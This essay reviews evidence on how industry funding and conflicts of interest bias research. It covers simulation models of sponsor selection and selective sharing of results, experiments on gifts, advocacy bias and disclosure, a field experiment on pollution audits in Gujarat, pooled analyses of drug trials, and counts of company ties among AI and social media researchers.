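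A rough calculation from the model's settings shows why this matters. New scientists are equally likely to start anywhere between 50 and 100 trials, so half start above the 75 needed for a public grant. If the sponsor adds 20 trials, anyone who started above 55 qualifies, which is 90% of the scientists it funds. The calculation also assumes that a public grant pays for another 100 trials, which is an invented figure.

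| Public funding | Average trials, with sponsor | Average trials, without sponsor | Advantage of sponsored scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 75 | 27% |
| Meritocratic | 185 | 125 | 48% |
| Selective | 145 | 125 | 16% |

The meritocratic agency gives more of its money to scientists the sponsor has already chosen, which increases their advantage. In the simulations, meritocratic funding made the field less likely to reach the right answer, while selective funding made it considerably more likely. The selective agency doesn't know which methods are accurate, and it helps only because it distributes money without regard to the sponsor's preferences, which reduces the sponsor's share of total funding.

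This would be hard to copy in practice, because the agency would need to know which work a sponsor had paid for. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared journal editors' CVs with published funding declarations and companies' lists of award winners. The public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a given technology company had funded an editor. An agency would also have to discount the reputation, staff and later grants that the sponsor's money had helped a scientist win. In the heart drug case, many of the industry-funded researchers also had government grants.

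### A sponsor that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the sponsor knows from the start how often each scientist's method will favour the drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that nobody has this information, and suspected that this assumption was driving the result. They built a model in which the sponsor has to find out by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program repeats choices that have worked.

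In their simulations, 100 scientists test a true hypothesis that the sponsor would like them to reject. A scientist's study supports the truth 55% of the time on average, but the rate varies with the scientist's methods. The sponsor decides whom to fund in each of 400 cycles. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a convenient result and less likely after an inconvenient one. The sponsor learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund. Half the time it chooses at random, because a sponsor that never experiments commits too early to a few scientists who got convenient results by chance.

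Contrary to the modellers' expectations, the sponsor still succeeded, and with enough diversity it could move the whole field to the false conclusion. If the scientists' rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16% of them use methods that give the wrong answer more often than not. At 10 points, about 31% do. As long as some of these scientists exist, the sponsor can find them given time.

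Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also tested a funder that picks scientists at random. When it worked alongside the sponsor, the field needed more diversity before the sponsor could pull it towards the false conclusion, though some simulations still failed to reach agreement on the truth. They suggest that funding lotteries are worth exploring, which is about as much as the result supports. They let either funder support as many scientists as it liked, so the sponsor could never outspend the lottery, and they didn't compare the lottery with funding on merit. Most real proposals for lotteries admit only applications that have passed a quality check. If reviewers judge quality by past output, a sponsor's money could still help scientists qualify for the draw by increasing their output.

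The 2023 model supports the claim that a sponsor can select useful scientists without inside knowledge. It doesn't retest the claim that these scientists then pass on their methods by training newcomers, because its scientists keep their methods throughout and no newcomers copy them. That claim still rests on the earlier model.

### Passing on only the convenient results

A sponsor may not need to fund any research. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modelled the tobacco industry's tactic of promoting independent studies that happened to suit it. In 1954, the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising such work to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

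This model also starts from Zollman's network. Scientists compare a familiar action that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers do no research, begin by doubting the new action, and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who reads every study and passes on only those in which the new action did badly. All the results are genuine, and nobody influences the scientists. Yet in many simulations the scientists agreed that the new action was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

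The propagandist relies on studies that mislead by chance. If the new action works 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has about a 26% chance of recording fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists running studies of that size would produce about five misleading results in every round. With 100 patients the chance falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. The tactic therefore works best when the difference between the actions is slight, the studies are small and policy makers consult few scientists. Adding scientists often helps the propagandist, who then has more studies to choose from while policy makers still listen to the same number of scientists.

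Weatherall and colleagues describe the average change in a policy maker's belief in the truth as a tug of war:

new belief = *Y*ₛ × *Y*ₚ × old belief

The scientists' effect, *Y*ₛ, is always above 1, and the propagandist's effect, *Y*ₚ, is always below 1. When their product is less than 1, policy makers drift towards the false belief, and they drift further the longer the scientific debate lasts.

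In another version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. Small studies are again the most useful. With enough money to test 1,000 patients, the best plan is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the new action fails. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new action, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. Sharing other people's results was still often more effective than producing new ones, and it is also cheaper and harder to detect.

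Sharing convenient results also combines well with industrial selection, since funding scientists who are likely to produce such results creates more of them to share. The results needn't be wrong or even friendly to industry in general. Tobacco companies supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because it drew attention to causes other than smoking. Hueper didn't have to soften his criticism of the asbestos industry to be useful to them.

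This model depends on policy makers taking the propagandist's selection of studies at face value. In the main version, they count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern. Weatherall and colleagues note that policy makers who knew they were seeing only one side could discount it. They don't model this, but they warn that some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.

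### What the conclusions depend on

The scientists in Holman and Bruner's model are also more trusting than real ones. They give every success equal weight, whichever method recorded it, and none of them can run a trial to show which methods are misleading, as real cardiologists eventually did. The model therefore fits best where a decisive test is slow, expensive or impossible, and where a sponsor can support a convenient method for years before anyone checks it. A well-meaning sponsor could have the same effect, such as a charity that funds only the approaches to AI safety it finds most promising.

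How fast a field shifts depends on how much extra work the money buys. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) estimated this for American biomedical laboratories with government grants in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*. An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more publications by people who had worked on the grants. The average laboratory's people produced about 27 a year, so the increase was 3%, far below the 50% in the illustration. With a 3% advantage, the favoured method would reach only 52% after three generations. At the same rate, a 50% advantage would cost roughly $1.7 million a year for each laboratory.

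These figures cover money added to the budgets of laboratories that mostly had funding already. A grant that a laboratory needed to exist would matter much more, and so might exclusive access to data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Meta gave selected academics rare access to its platforms. The two academic leaders already had ties to the company, the researchers they recruited had to have worked with it before, and Meta had to approve every experiment. Such access can lead to papers in top journals, and later to posts as editors and reviewers.

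The assumption about training is harder to check. Sattari and colleagues found that extra money increased the employment of research staff and faculty more than that of students, which suggests that a laboratory's influence on newcomers may grow more slowly than its budget. But about 60% of graduate students' publications appeared after they had left the laboratory, so any habits they took with them could spread widely. The model assumes that students keep their supervisors' methods, but the study didn't record whether they did.

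Dunja Šešelja, replying to Rubin, argues that a simple model that has passed only a basic test of plausibility can suggest hypotheses, but that researchers need to compare it with data before relying on it for policy. Getting the same result under different settings isn't enough, since every version may share the same unrealistic assumption. In the models here, that assumption could be that scientists are trusting or that students are faithful.

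In their social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, collaboration or employment. A tenth of the 1,210 authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Industrial selection would produce these patterns, but the study can't rule out two other explanations: companies may approach researchers who are already famous, or the researchers may have changed their interests after the money arrived.

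To separate these explanations, a study would have to record researchers' topics and methods before any company approached them, then follow both those who got support and similar researchers who didn't. Under pure selection, the two groups would differ from the start and neither would change course after the funding decision. If funding changes researchers' views, the funded group would change course afterwards. The study would also have to follow the researchers' students long enough to see which methods they use in their own laboratories. Companies' records of rejected applicants would help a great deal, but the companies would have to agree to release them.

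## Experiments on payment, gifts and judgement

A researcher who takes a company's money and later writes favourably about it may have agreed with the company all along. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who receives the money or who each person works for, ideally at random. If the groups then behave differently, and the difference is too large to be chance, the payment or the role must have caused it.

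### A small gift at someone else's expense

In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) had students in Munich buy products for other students. In each of 20 rounds, a decision maker chose one of two products for a client and earned 20 tokens whichever they chose. The products were lotteries, such as an even chance of winning the client 5 or 11 tokens. The producer of the chosen product earned 16 tokens and the other producer earned nothing. Before anyone saw the products, one producer could give the decision maker two tokens.

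The design removed the usual selfish reasons for returning a favour. Everyone was anonymous and had new partners each round, and the producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked. The decision maker also couldn't infer quality from the gift, since the giver hadn't seen the product yet.

In Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 working paper, which covers 356 students, decision makers chose the potential giver's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible, 68% of the time after a gift, and 21% of the time when the potential giver could have given one but kept it. In four of the rounds, that product was clearly worse, by an average of six tokens. Almost half the decision makers still chose it after a gift, compared with fewer than one in ten when gifts were impossible.

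Afterwards, the decision makers estimated quite accurately how often they had chosen what the client wanted, although they believed that gifts had influenced other people more. When students bought for themselves, a gift had less effect, and it had none if the giver's product was much worse. They were more willing to repay a favour when a client bore the cost.

The published study, *You owe me* (American Economic Association, 2017), involved 740 students and again found that larger gifts had less effect. In the working paper, tripling the gift reduced the share choosing the giver's product from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that people expect a producer to pass on such a valuable gift, and so feel less grateful for it. Even the tripled gift was worth less than a third of the wage for one round, so the result doesn't show that a large research grant is safer than a free lunch.

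The researchers also let some clients offer the decision maker a share of the profits. Only 30% of clients did, and gifts had a weaker effect when they did. When clients could have shared but didn't, almost 70% of decision makers chose the giver's product even when it was much worse. If the same is true of research, critics may be more inclined to favour a company that pays them when public funders could have supported them but didn't.

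### Working for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for a less deliberate kind of bias. They asked whether people who take a side can judge impartially again when they have a reason to be accurate.

The researchers recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information. The agents advised their own side on the price, then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

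The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had the same information, so the gap of almost $8 million is evidence of bias even if the professors were wrong about the company's value. The agents suspected that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

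Some agents earned a flat fee, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others could hope for future business from the client. The type of pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee leaned towards their client. In an experiment with another 112 people, agents who had chatted with their client for a few minutes did not differ significantly from agents who had never met them. But with about 19 agents in each condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

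Moore and colleagues concluded that being accountable to one side biased the agents more than money did. This fits a claim made in the argument over Carlsmith's shares, that colleagues bias people more than equity does. It also suggests that people shouldn't be confident they would notice the bias.

Experienced professionals showed a similar bias. The same researchers gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. These auditors had reason to be careful because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent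 form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it. Threatening them with punishment is unlikely to help much, because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have.

### Does disclosure help?

Institutions often respond to a conflict of interest by requiring people to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe disclosure as the one constant across very different conflict-of-interest policies. Disclosure should work if the audience can judge how far to discount the advice, and if disclosing the conflict doesn't make the advice worse.

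*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest, with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw for about ten seconds from a distance. They earned more for accurate guesses, and got advice from students who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. The guessers learned about this conflict of interest in only one version of the experiment.

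The six jars were worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results:

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

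Disclosure made the advice more inflated and the guesses less accurate. Its effect on the guessers' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount the advice, or because they felt that misleading someone was fair after a warning. Guessers did discount the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4.

The experiment was flawed because people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes helped them. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Cain describes a follow-up in which 261 people advised on or guessed house prices, which they judged better than the jars. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 on average when they did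 not disclose it and $255,000 when they had to declare it in writing. The guessers discounted this advice significantly, but disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

People find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students estimated quantities such as the size of the American population after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, or too low, had no significant effect.

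Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people may trust advice less after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest but feel more pressure to follow it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results on disclosure are mixed. They argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If so, those successes are a poor guide to how well disclosure works against unintended bias. In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, telling clients about the gift and the decision maker's choice had almost no effect on what decision makers chose. Those clients couldn't overrule the choice, so decision makers had no reason to exaggerate in order to persuade them.

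Disclosure might also discourage people from accepting payments. Experiments miss this effect if the advisers can't refuse. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In their own coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

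Readers of a sponsored study are better protected than the coin guessers because they can examine its methods and compare it with other studies. But a funding declaration shows only the likely direction of any bias, so they still have to guess its size.

### Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Another remedy is to stop an institution from choosing and paying its own examiner. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested this in Gujarat, India, where the High Court had made environmental audits compulsory in 1996 for the most polluting factories. Under the court's scheme, each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

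The regulator's reviews of auditors were mostly a formality, although the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back their audit work or given it up for consulting. This resembles industrial selection, since the work increasingly went to auditors who would do it cheaply and with little scrutiny.

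Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explained the incentives with a simple model. A plant that is over the limit can clean up, accept a fine or buy a false report. The extra amount it must pay the auditor for a false report is

*qV* − Δ*V*

where *q* is the chance that the regulator discovers the truth and bars the auditor, *V* is the future business that a lenient auditor would then lose, and Δ*V* is the part of that business that comes from being known as lenient.

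Suppose that *V* is 100, Δ*V* is 10 and the fine is 25 (all invented figures). If the chance of discovery is 5%, the price of a false report is 5 − 10 = −5, so an auditor would charge less for a false report than for a true one. The price exceeds the fine only when the chance of discovery is above 35%. If someone else assigns the auditor and pays a flat fee, the plant can no longer offer extra for a false report, and the auditor has no reason to lie once the chance of discovery reaches 10%, where *qV* equals Δ*V*. Independent payment therefore makes checks more effective, provided that plants don't pay auditors secretly.

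The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

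Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while back-checks found that 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, audits under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checks to show that a plant complied. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of particulate readings under the new system were still just below the limit.

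In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditors worked under both systems at the same time. These 15 reported more truthfully at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. It was most common for the pollutants most likely to get a plant into trouble, and some of these were cheap to measure, so auditors weren't just saving themselves effort. This makes the experiment better evidence about corruption than about the unintended bias that Moore and colleagues found.

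The plants also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2012 that average concentrations had fallen by 0.165 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and J-PAL gives a later figure of 0.21. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the legal limit was 30.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because plants responded to honest reports mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them. In the past, the regulator had threatened to close or cut off power to more than 70% of the plants that were over ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of those just above it.

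It is harder to tell which changes made auditors more honest. Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and the possibility of back-checks together, so the design can't separate their effects. The fee was also much higher than the roughly 24,000 rupees plants usually paid. Comparing the same auditors under both systems doesn't solve this, because they earned more for the centrally paid audits. The researchers reply that an auditor could have pocketed the extra money, which is true, but the higher fee also meant auditors could afford to do the work properly.

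The accuracy payments began a year later, which offers some evidence about their separate effect. After adjusting for trends over time, the researchers found that auditors under the new system reported higher pollution once these payments began. But the researchers didn't randomise this change, and the result depends on how they modelled the trends. The same method also showed that auditors reported more plants as compliant in the second year, whereas greater honesty should have led them to report fewer.

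Another part of the experiment doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that this led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimate was too uncertain to show that extra inspections reduce pollution less than independent audits do.

The Pollution Control Board later revised its rules. Its new scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic experts, and it cited the study, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the research. J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results if other audit markets adopt versions of these reforms, but according to the 2012 paper, the findings might not apply to other countries or to sectors such as finance. For the reforms to succeed, someone must be able to check the auditor's work.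 An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model is safe to release, so a differing second opinion doesn't show that the first was biased.

### From short tasks to careers

The students in Munich spent about an hour in the laboratory and earned around €12.50 on average. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, but auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, and the experimenters reassigned them each year. Researchers at a company may work with the same people for a decade and keep much of their savings in its shares, which gives them far longer to become loyal and far more to lose by leaving. But a large financial stake is harder to overlook than two tokens, and other people are more likely to watch for its effects.

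The laboratory participants also had to accept what they were given, whereas real critics can refuse a grant or a job. Decision makers in Munich had to keep any gift they received, and the coin-jar advisers couldn't give up their bonus for high guesses. If critics with the firmest convictions refuse most often, the ones who accept may be easier to influence than critics in general.

Finally, nobody in these experiments had spent years opposing the person who paid them. A critic who has already attacked an institution in public may be harder to sway than a student choosing between two lotteries, and would be embarrassed to change position without a good reason. To test this directly, researchers would need committed critics willing to let chance decide which of them took a job at the institution.

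## Comparisons of industry-funded and independent research

Nobody has run that experiment on committed critics. Most evidence about real research comes from comparing company-funded studies with independent ones. These comparisons often show a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do. Sponsors could cause this by getting researchers to change their results, or by picking researchers who already lean their way (industrial selection). They can also shape a field without affecting any single result, by paying for work on topics that don't threaten them.

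### Passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made one of the best-known comparisons in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the articles and concluded in 29 of them (94%) that passive smoking is not harmful. Other authors reached that conclusion in 10 of the remaining 75 (13%).

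Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Industry ties were the only factor that significantly predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 and a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 16.4 to 476.5. In plain percentages, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. The odds ratio is much larger than that, and its interval is wide, because only two articles by authors with ties concluded otherwise.

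The authors reviewed much the same evidence, so differences in topic can't explain much of the gap. But the comparison can't show whether the industry's money changed their minds or went to people who already doubted the danger. Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which contain examples of the industry recruiting people, steering topics and changing a conclusion.

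Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how tobacco companies recruited teams of scientific consultants around the world. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting give the purpose as "to keep the controversy alive". Law firms representing the companies also paid for research, and their lawyers chose the projects. Some projects examined whether genes, stress or low-protein diets might account for illnesses that other scientists blamed on smoking.

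The clearest example of a sponsor changing a conclusion is in *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005), which compares drafts of an article that Philip Morris commissioned in 1997. The company asked a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review all the possible risk factors for sudden infant death. In his first draft, he concluded that smoking during pregnancy and exposure to smoke after birth were independent risk factors. Philip Morris executives then sent him comments and met with him. In the version published in 2001, he and his co-author called the effects of smoke after birth "less well established". They cited some new evidence, including another industry-funded review and a study too small to settle the question. They disclosed the company's funding but not its executives' part in shaping the text. By 2004, other medical articles had cited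 the review at least 19 times.

This is much stronger evidence of influence than a difference between two groups of authors, because the same person reached different conclusions before and after hearing from the sponsor. But it is one article, and it became public only through litigation. Nobody knows how many other sponsored papers have a similar history.

### Drug and device trials

Medicine has the most comparisons of this kind, partly because most clinical trial reports declare who paid. Researchers have published hundreds since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

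A risk ratio of 1 in the table would mean that sponsored and other studies did equally well. Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment.

| Finding in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
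| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent trials found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored trials did. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for conclusions.

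Sponsored studies did better on blinding and no differently on the other standard checks, such as whether the investigators had assigned patients to treatments properly and kept track of them afterwards. These checks assess how fairly a trial tested its question, but not whether the question was a good one. A company can compare its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one, assign patients to the two drugs flawlessly, and get a result that is accurate but doesn't help doctors. It can also choose a convenient outcome, as the makers of heart drugs did when they measured irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. If it publishes only the trials that had favorable results, each one may pass every check while the published evidence as a whole is misleading. A paper's conclusion may also be more favorable than its results, which affects anyone who reads only the last paragraph.

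Cochrane concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but the pooled comparison can't establish this by itself, because companies might pay to test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

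Oostrom's main analysis covered 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug beat the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. When the drug's manufacturer or marketer was involved, the advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger, about half the average. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. The sponsorship effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which rival companies have opposite interests. For antipsychotics alone, the sample was too small to show a significant effect.

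Most of the effect came from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and most of the difference disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Dosage, trial length and patients' characteristics did not explain the effect. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, though other norms were changing at the same time.

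Oostrom's study separates the explanations unusually well. It confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, so earlier comparisons had partly measured the choice of which drugs to compare. With the drugs held constant, sponsors still changed the published results, mainly by leaving some out. If sponsors had instead hired investigators who tended to find what the company wanted, the unpublished trials should have favoured them as well. Some of the effect remains unexplained, so the choice of investigators could still contribute. That choice might also matter more in fields without the standard rating scales that psychiatrists use, where researchers have more freedom over what to measure.

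*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders (odds ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). Outside funders may make disappointing results harder to suppress, or they may pay for trials whose outcome is less certain. A sample of highly cited trials also can't show how many other trials failed without attracting attention.

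### University AI researchers and company money

Research on the technology industry began by counting researchers' financial ties to companies, because there were no standard trials to compare. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), an early and much-quoted example, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It used the CVs and websites of tenure-track computer science researchers at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to record whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies.

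Their best-known figure is that 58% of AI ethics faculty had received such funding, or 19 of the 33 people for whom they found enough information. Those 33 came from a group of 49 who had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or effects on society between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Faculty | Total | Funding history known | Had company funding | Share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% |
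| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% |

The true share would be 39% if none of the other 16 ethics researchers had company funding, and 71% if all of them did. Under a wider definition that included jobs, internships and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 had received company support. The share for ethics researchers is the same as for AI researchers in general, so there is no sign that companies were singling out people who studied ethics. Still, it would have been hard to find an AI ethicist at these universities who had never had company support.

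Abdalla and Abdalla argued that faculty who need grants will adapt their work to suit the companies. That is plausible, but their data cover only who received money, not what anyone wrote before or after receiving it. The data therefore can't show that funding changed results or topics, or that companies chose sympathetic people. Abdalla and Abdalla were careful not to claim that the companies intended to influence academia, since no lawsuit had opened the companies' files as lawsuits had with tobacco. They also found that Google had made the same argument about funding when it questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of Google, because Oracle had funded the group.

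Companies can also influence researchers who never take their money, by making the tools they use. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) studied this in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. In a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, one of the field's main conferences, 44 had at least one author from industry, and 87 used a pre-trained model, one that someone else had already trained on a large amount of text. Companies had produced nearly all such models.

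Aitken and colleagues also recorded the datasets, models and earlier best scores that each paper relied on. In every category, most of those from 2022 came from industry, compared with only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive. That baseline may be too low, since it covers minor venues as well as leading ones. But papers do rely on industry's work, and this probably affects which topics researchers choose. In the sample, academics wrote 11 papers that analysed existing methods and companies wrote five, while companies introduced more new datasets and models, which cost more to make. Aitken and colleagues say their findings do not prove capture. A researcher may use a company's model because it is the best one available, or to show its flaws.

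### What companies and universities study in AI safety

The more recent *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares topics directly. It identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Each institution got credit for its share of a paper's authors.

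Company research concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and testing, while academics paid much more attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to problems that arise once a system is in use. They found such words in about 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, show that the gap varied by subject.

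| Subject | Academic papers | Corporate papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and factual or coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies devoted about a third as much of their research to misinformation as universities did, but twice as much to errors. Commercial interest might explain this difference, because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But the numbers are small, and keyword searches miss papers that use different words. Universities also did little research on most of these subjects, so company priorities can't be the whole explanation. Overall, safety and reliability made up a slightly larger share of corporate research (16%)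 than of academic research (12%).

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that the gravest danger comes from powerful models themselves. If that is right, some of the difference comes from who chooses to work at AI companies. People who worry about models escaping human control would probably study alignment wherever they worked. The data can't separate this from pressure by employers, because they show where authors worked but not what they had studied before. They also don't include funding, so a professor with a company grant counts as an academic.

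Access does not seem to explain the pattern. Companies can study models before anyone else sees them, but they also hold the records of product use that outsiders need to study misinformation or addiction, and they have published little about either. They may be studying both privately, which a count of published papers would not show.

### Social media research

In a 2026 study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of prominent social media papers had authors with company ties. Only 20% of the papers mentioned a tie anywhere, and 42% of those whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests had one. If many papers in the "independent" group have undisclosed ties, comparisons that rely on declared funding will understate the difference between industry-funded and independent research.

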